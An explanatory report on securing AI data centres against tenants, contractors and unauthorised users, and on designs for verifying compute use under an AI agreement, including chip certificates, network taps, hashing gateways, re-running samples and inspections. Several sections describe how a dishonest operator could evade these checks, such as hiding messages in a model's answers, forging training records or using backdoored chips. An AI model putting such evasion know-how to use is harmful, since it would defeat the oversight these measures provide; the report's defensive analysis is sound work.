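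In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It now says that companies can build these centres with proven technology. The two statements are compatible because running a fixed model is a much narrower task than developing one. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next steps, so the case that these centres would work rests on engineering arguments rather than experience with a finished site.

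The design's limited outside connections would make it unsuitable for AI agents that need to browse the web, and its fixed software would delay model improvements. Restricted physical access would probably slow repairs, so an operator might need spare servers. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and trials, and accepts that these constraints make them unsuitable for general use.

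A shared colocation hall could not meet such requirements, though a landlord could build a facility for a single tenant. Fixed software would also make the chips less useful to an unauthorised user, who would struggle to run anything except the approved model. For the same reason, a company could not use the design for bare-metal rental. The owner still chooses which model is approved and who may use it.

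### The threat from neighbours and contractors

Shah and Feldman argue that colocation can place an American company's AI models "just one rack away" from a Chinese tenant, which must obey Beijing's intelligence laws. Space is so scarce that tenants accept whatever is available, and landlords rarely tell them who else is in the building. Shah is a former national security official at the Commerce Department, and Feldman is a law student who worked as an AI engineer for the government.

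They describe this threat as "virtually unnoticed", which is an overstatement, because RAND had ruled out shared machines at SL3 and shared rooms at SL4 two years earlier. Their description of neighbouring racks also fits small tenants better than large ones. A start-up with four racks is more exposed than a tenant with a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. That cluster needs 12,500 eight-GPU servers, enough to fill whole halls, so its nearest neighbour would usually be behind a wall.

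Data centre landlords already have physical defences. *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026), an article for a data centre trade association, lists guards, badges, cameras, visitor logs, cages and mantraps (pairs of doors that let one person through at a time) among the industry's usual concerns.

A cage is a locked metal enclosure around one tenant's racks. It stops other tenants from opening the servers, but not a technician with the key. It also may not stop a device outside the cage from measuring the servers' electromagnetic signals. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract encryption keys from a computer in another room. This would probably be harder in a hall full of working servers, but IAPS thinks current AI hardware is poorly defended against such attacks.

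Escorts help if they understand the work well enough to recognise an unnecessary part. A contractor who comes every day may have a badge and no escort. Cameras can record who opened a rack, but usually not what that person did inside a server. If the landlord keeps footage for 90 days, as Apple expects, the recording will be gone by the time someone finds an implant four months later. Intruders can also attack the cameras. In 2021, a group broke into the security company Verkada and gained access to about 150,000 cameras, including some in Tesla factories and jails.

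These controls should work well against a neighbour who has no reason to be in the cage, but less well against a contractor who has permission to enter. They also depend on people following the rules. SecurityInfoWatch's *Data Center Hyper Growth Is Outpacing Security Execution, ISC West Panel Says* (2026) reports that speakers on an industry panel named human error as the main risk as data centres expand.

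The public record also contains more evidence for the threat from contractors than for the threat from neighbours. In one of RAND's examples, attackers posing as cleaners installed keystroke recorders at a London bank. In another, masked thieves overpowered a guard at a Chicago colocation site and stole server equipment, in the site's fourth break-in in two years. The first case did not involve a data centre, and neither involved a neighbouring tenant. RAND chose its examples to illustrate each attack, so they do not show how often these attacks happen.

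Some incidents may also go unreported. IAPS points out that most AI companies do not have to report security incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023.

With restricted compute, though, a landlord should worry more about whether a paying tenant is, or works for, an unauthorised user than about tampering. Megaspeed, for example, was an ordinary tenant in a building run by an American-owned landlord.

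Shah and Feldman recommend that companies with advanced AI systems at least find out who the other tenants in their data centres are. This is worth asking, but the landlord may refuse to say, and a name is of little use if the tenant is a front company. A separate room with its own guards offers protection whoever the other tenants are.

### A shelved rule on Chinese equipment

Shah and Feldman report that the Commerce Department drafted a rule to restrict the sale of Chinese equipment for data centres in the United States. The Trump administration shelved the rule in early 2026, along with other restrictions on Chinese technology, to avoid antagonising Beijing after a dispute over rare earths. IAPS had recommended a similar restriction after a survey of which components come from China.

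The rule could have made it harder to deliver altered equipment, but it would not have addressed threats from neighbouring tenants or dishonest customers. It also would not have applied abroad, where Shah and Feldman say most new data centres are being built. Its value would have depended partly on how it defined Chinese equipment. Aivres, which supplied Megaspeed, is an American company owned by China's Inspur, for example. Country of origin is also only a rough guide to risk, since attackers can tamper with products made outside China.

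Other restrictions remain. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) points to the Covered List, through which the Federal Communications Commission bans some foreign-made data centre equipment. A 2024 proposal would have dealt with dishonest customers more directly by requiring American cloud companies to verify who was using their servers to train AI models, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead.

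### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 cover

Landlords and cloud companies often offer customers assurance through certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An outside auditor certifies that a company identifies its risks, chooses measures to reduce them and checks whether those measures work. The certificate applies only to the sites and activities in its stated scope. The company can also leave out measures listed in the standard if it justifies the decision, so two certified landlords may protect their buildings very differently.

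SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Type 2 is much more useful to a tenant because it lists the tests and any failures. The tenant should also check which suppliers the auditor left out. When Ernst & Young audited Apple's servers for a related type of report, it did not test the controls at Apple's landlords.

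Both are reasonable evidence that a landlord follows routine security procedures. An auditor can check a sample of records to see whether the landlord cancelled departing workers' badges or logged visitors. But neither standard requires the frequent sweeps of SL3 or guards independent of the landlord. Auditors also don't normally open servers to look for implants or compare the servers' firmware with the manufacturer's reference values.

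A tenant in a shared building may need to read several reports together. The landlord's may cover the doors and cameras, and the chip owner's its software and staff, with neither covering a contractor who repairs the servers. The reports would not normally identify the people using a tenant's chips, so a landlord could pass both audits while its largest tenant secretly supplied computing power to an unauthorised user.

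## Verification designs for operators who are not trusted

An auditor relies heavily on records that the audited company keeps, so an audit is weak evidence about a company whose managers mean to deceive. Researchers who study how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement assume that the company running the data centre is under suspicion, that its government is helping it, and that neither side trusts the other's chips. Even under these assumptions, on-site inspection could begin almost immediately. Most of the technical methods need years of development, partly because the checking machines also need trustworthy chips.

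*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into four questions: whether the operator ran the jobs it declared, whether those jobs followed the rules, whether its known data centres ran anything else, and whether it has other data centres that nobody knows about. An operator can cheat if any one of these goes unchecked. The paper covers work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so some of its methods could miss a customer using a few hundred.

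### Certificates signed by the chips

Attestation describes the software a machine started with, and a workload certificate would also describe the job the machine ran. In the design by Baker and colleagues, the operator labels each job as training or as running a finished model, and declares where in memory the model and its data will be. Software the operator cannot remove compares these labels with what the job does, and the chip signs the result. A certificate might confirm, for example, that a particular model came from a particular program and set of data.

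A dishonest operator would want to delete the certificate for a forbidden job. To reveal the deletion, the chip could keep a count of certificates that only goes up, or each certificate could state how many chip-hours the job took. If 1,000 chips ran for 30 days (720,000 chip-hours) and the certificates accounted for 600,000 chip-hours, the operator would have to explain the other 120,000.

This could expose an outsider secretly using known chips. But a certificate, like an attestation report, does not identify the customer, so it would not expose a front company.

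The design assumes that nobody can turn off the locked software unnoticed or steal the chip's signing key, but researchers have already stolen such keys from Intel servers. Every chip in the cluster also has to take part, so the chips would need to check their neighbours. A limited version of these certificates exists, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation AI chips are secure enough to rely on. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

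### Monitoring devices on the network

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most about a cluster's work, but those links are so fast and so tightly integrated that adding taps would mean redesigning the hardware. Taps between servers are easier to install but reveal less. Even there, recording 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only random samples. According to Baker and colleagues, no one yet knows how to tell from such records whether a cluster ran only its declared jobs.

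*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring only the cables that leave the building. A gateway first overwrites the parts of each data packet where the operator could hide a message, such as arbitrary reference numbers. To generate the replacement numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result. The gateway then releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the operator could also encode a message in tiny delays.

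Finally, the gateway sends the inspector a hash of the contents, while the operator keeps the originals. Months later, the inspector can pick a hash and demand the data behind it, and only the original data will match. The operator also has reason to distrust the gateway, which could be a spying device. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, therefore gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the inspector.

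The gateway would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it would not stop the work itself. The designers also leave incoming traffic largely unrestricted. The biggest leak they expect is in the answers that a language model gives to customers. Small rounding differences can change a word from one run to the next, so an inspector has to tolerate some variation, and a dishonest operator could use that variation to carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that makes

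200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures, by comparison, could leak only about a thousand bits a day. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable already exists and could close most of the larger gap.

Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design works only if the building has no hidden radio or cable that bypasses the gateway, which may be harder to ensure than building the device.

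### Re-running a sample of the work

A hash proves that the operator has not changed its records, but the records could have been false from the start. The inspector can test them by repeating some of the work. For a training run, the operator hands over copies of the model saved during training. The inspector picks two neighbouring copies at random, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result roughly matches the later copy. For a finished model, the inspector repeats a random sample of requests.

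An operator might try to forge the training record by splicing together pieces of different training runs, or by writing training code that merely copies in a model prepared earlier. Requiring random starting values and a random order for the training data makes a forgery much harder to prepare. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and Baker and colleagues accept that a new kind of forgery might get past them.

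Re-running can test only the jobs that the operator declares. To find hidden ones, the inspector could measure the chips' power draw and use it to estimate their total work. That estimate is rough because a chip may run at anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its maximum speed, depending on the job, and power draw has no simple relation to that speed.

The inspector would be handling the operator's most valuable secrets, so both sides have to trust the place where the re-running happens. Baker and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the inspector supplies and runs the computers, while the operator controls the room around them. The operator can search people as they leave, block radio signals with a metal lining and limit the output to little more than "pass" or "fail". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the need for mutually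 trusted computing "a tall order".

### Inspectors, cameras and staff

The same paper argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to show whether any leave. They could also enforce limits on linking chips, for example by slowing the connections out of each group of 128, and check those limits without seeing any code.

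Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing a building with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

Inspectors on site can find missing chips and unexplained cables, but they can learn little about what the chips are computing. They must also be able to tell real equipment from fake, which officials allegedly failed to do in the Supermicro case.

Hidden sites are a harder problem than known ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that at a known site the operator can always switch the chips off as a fallback, and the inspector can check that they stay off. But they report that satellites may miss data centres below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. That is 13 times the number at which renting to Chinese companies requires a US licence.

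Employees may also reveal a violation through a whistleblower programme, an interview or a foreign intelligence service. These methods need little new technology and work best on large projects. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, so many people would have to keep quiet about a secret version of either. A rental business needs far fewer employees, and they may know little about the business, as Megaspeed's Singapore staff did.

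### Why the trusted data centre is a circular idea

To repeat part of a large training run in a reasonable time, the trusted facility needs fast AI chips, ideally the same type the operator uses. But those chips may contain backdoors. A compromised chip could falsely report a match whenever it detected a secret pattern in the data, or leak the operator's AI model to the inspector's government.

Nobody can yet rule out a backdoor in the fastest chips. Imaging destroys the chip and needs a design file that may itself contain the backdoor. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available defences and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. According to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, nuclear arms control researchers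 have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

### Proposed ways around it

Baker and colleagues mainly propose six layers of verification that fail for different reasons: features built into the chips, network taps, physical sensors combined with re-running computations, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation and the failures were independent, all six would miss it about 1.6 percent of the time.

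The layers' failures would probably not be fully independent. If the operator's chips and the re-running facility's chips come from the same maker, one backdoor could defeat two layers. An attacker can also build a copy of the whole system and practise until an attack works against every technical layer at once. More layers also produce more false alarms, and a government caught cheating could blame a malfunction. I still find layering the most convincing proposal, mainly because the human layers don't depend on chips. Whoever designs the backdoor or installs the hidden cable may reveal it.

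Another approach is to trust fast chips as little as possible. A tap that only copies traffic and computes hashes can be a simple device with no software, and it can probably use an older generation of chip, which is easier to check by imaging. Both sides can inspect a glass splitter under a microscope.

Cankaya extends this idea to the re-run. A small, simple computer sends only the inputs to a fast, untrusted chip and keeps the operator's claimed result secret from it. The chip returns its own result, and the simple computer compares the two. A backdoored chip cannot just confirm the operator's claim, because it never receives the claim. However, the operator supplies the inputs and might hide the false result in them for the chip to find.

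A check on different hardware would make that trick harder. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party, with parts from separate suppliers. All three receive the same data, and no verdict leaves the room unless all three agree. A deliberate disagreement could still leak one bit, so the two sides would have to settle in advance how many faults to tolerate.

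Baker and colleagues suggest converting the operator's program to run on chips that the inspector's side made. Emulating the operator's chips in software would remove the need for those chips, but one expert Baker's team interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

To guard against tampering with the monitoring devices, both sides would agree on one simple published design, have a batch made, and use a joint random draw to decide which devices to install and which to take apart in a laboratory. A manufacturer that altered a large share of the batch would probably be caught, though a single altered device could go undetected. This method suits a network tap much better than a GPU because a tap has far less circuitry to inspect.

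### Prototypes in 2026

The builders of the first pilots describe them as early steps. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project on two servers with 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. Lucid's equipment is meant to check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model is loaded. The institute will try to defeat it with a test plan Lucid does not see in advance, and will publish the results even if they are bad. This should make the results much more credible than a company's tests of its own product.

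Lucid aims to estimate computing work from power draw to within 10 percent. In a cluster of 10,000 H100s, a 10 percent error could hide the work of 1,000 chips, which is more than the US licence threshold. Lucid says that the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to extend it to 100,000 chips.

The British engineering company Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid reports that Amodo's review of the field rates tap installation, physical audits and the security of the computers that do the re-running as "not on track". Attempts to defeat re-running systems had not started.

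In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the head of Amodo estimates that the AI verification field has about 15 full-time engineers worldwide and has spent less than £15 million. The author has an interest in attracting more money, but a field that small would help explain why so many of the designs remain on paper. The article calls for governments and companies to test the methods together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear verification.

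### What a landlord and tenant could use now

Landlords and tenants usually face an easier version of the problem. Both may be willing to trust Nvidia, since neither has much reason to think it is secretly helping the other. A neutral laboratory could then re-run work for them on ordinary GPUs, and they wouldn't need three clusters from three supply chains. But they can't assume that a chip owner with access to the servers will leave the servers alone.

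| Measure | Could they use it today? | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Yes, if the lease allows unannounced visits | A front company using genuine chips at the declared site |
| Power and traffic records | Yes, with the landlord's meters and commercial taps | Hidden work done in place of declared work |
| Signed reports from chips | Partly, through attestation at start-up | A stolen key, or a job loaded later |
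| Re-running | Partly, if the customer has a copy of the model | Work done for other customers |
| Gateway that hashes all traffic | No | Hidden messages in a model's answers |

Traffic recording is already in commercial use. Cankaya points out that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic. A colocation landlord could install similar taps with the tenant's consent. Encryption would hide the contents, but the landlord could still see how much data went to which addresses and ask about traffic that did not fit the tenant's declared business.

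A customer who pays a provider to run an openly available model can repeat some requests on its own machine and compare the answers to see whether the provider is running that model. This protects the customer from a cheaper substitute, but it gives the landlord no information about who else is using the chips.

The landlord's strongest power is to cut off the electricity, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as a last resort. To do this without breaching the lease, the landlord would need a clause that allows disconnection if the tenant refuses an inspection or cannot explain its records. An honest tenant might accept such a clause if an independent engineer had to confirm the problem first, since a mistaken shutdown could ruin weeks of work.
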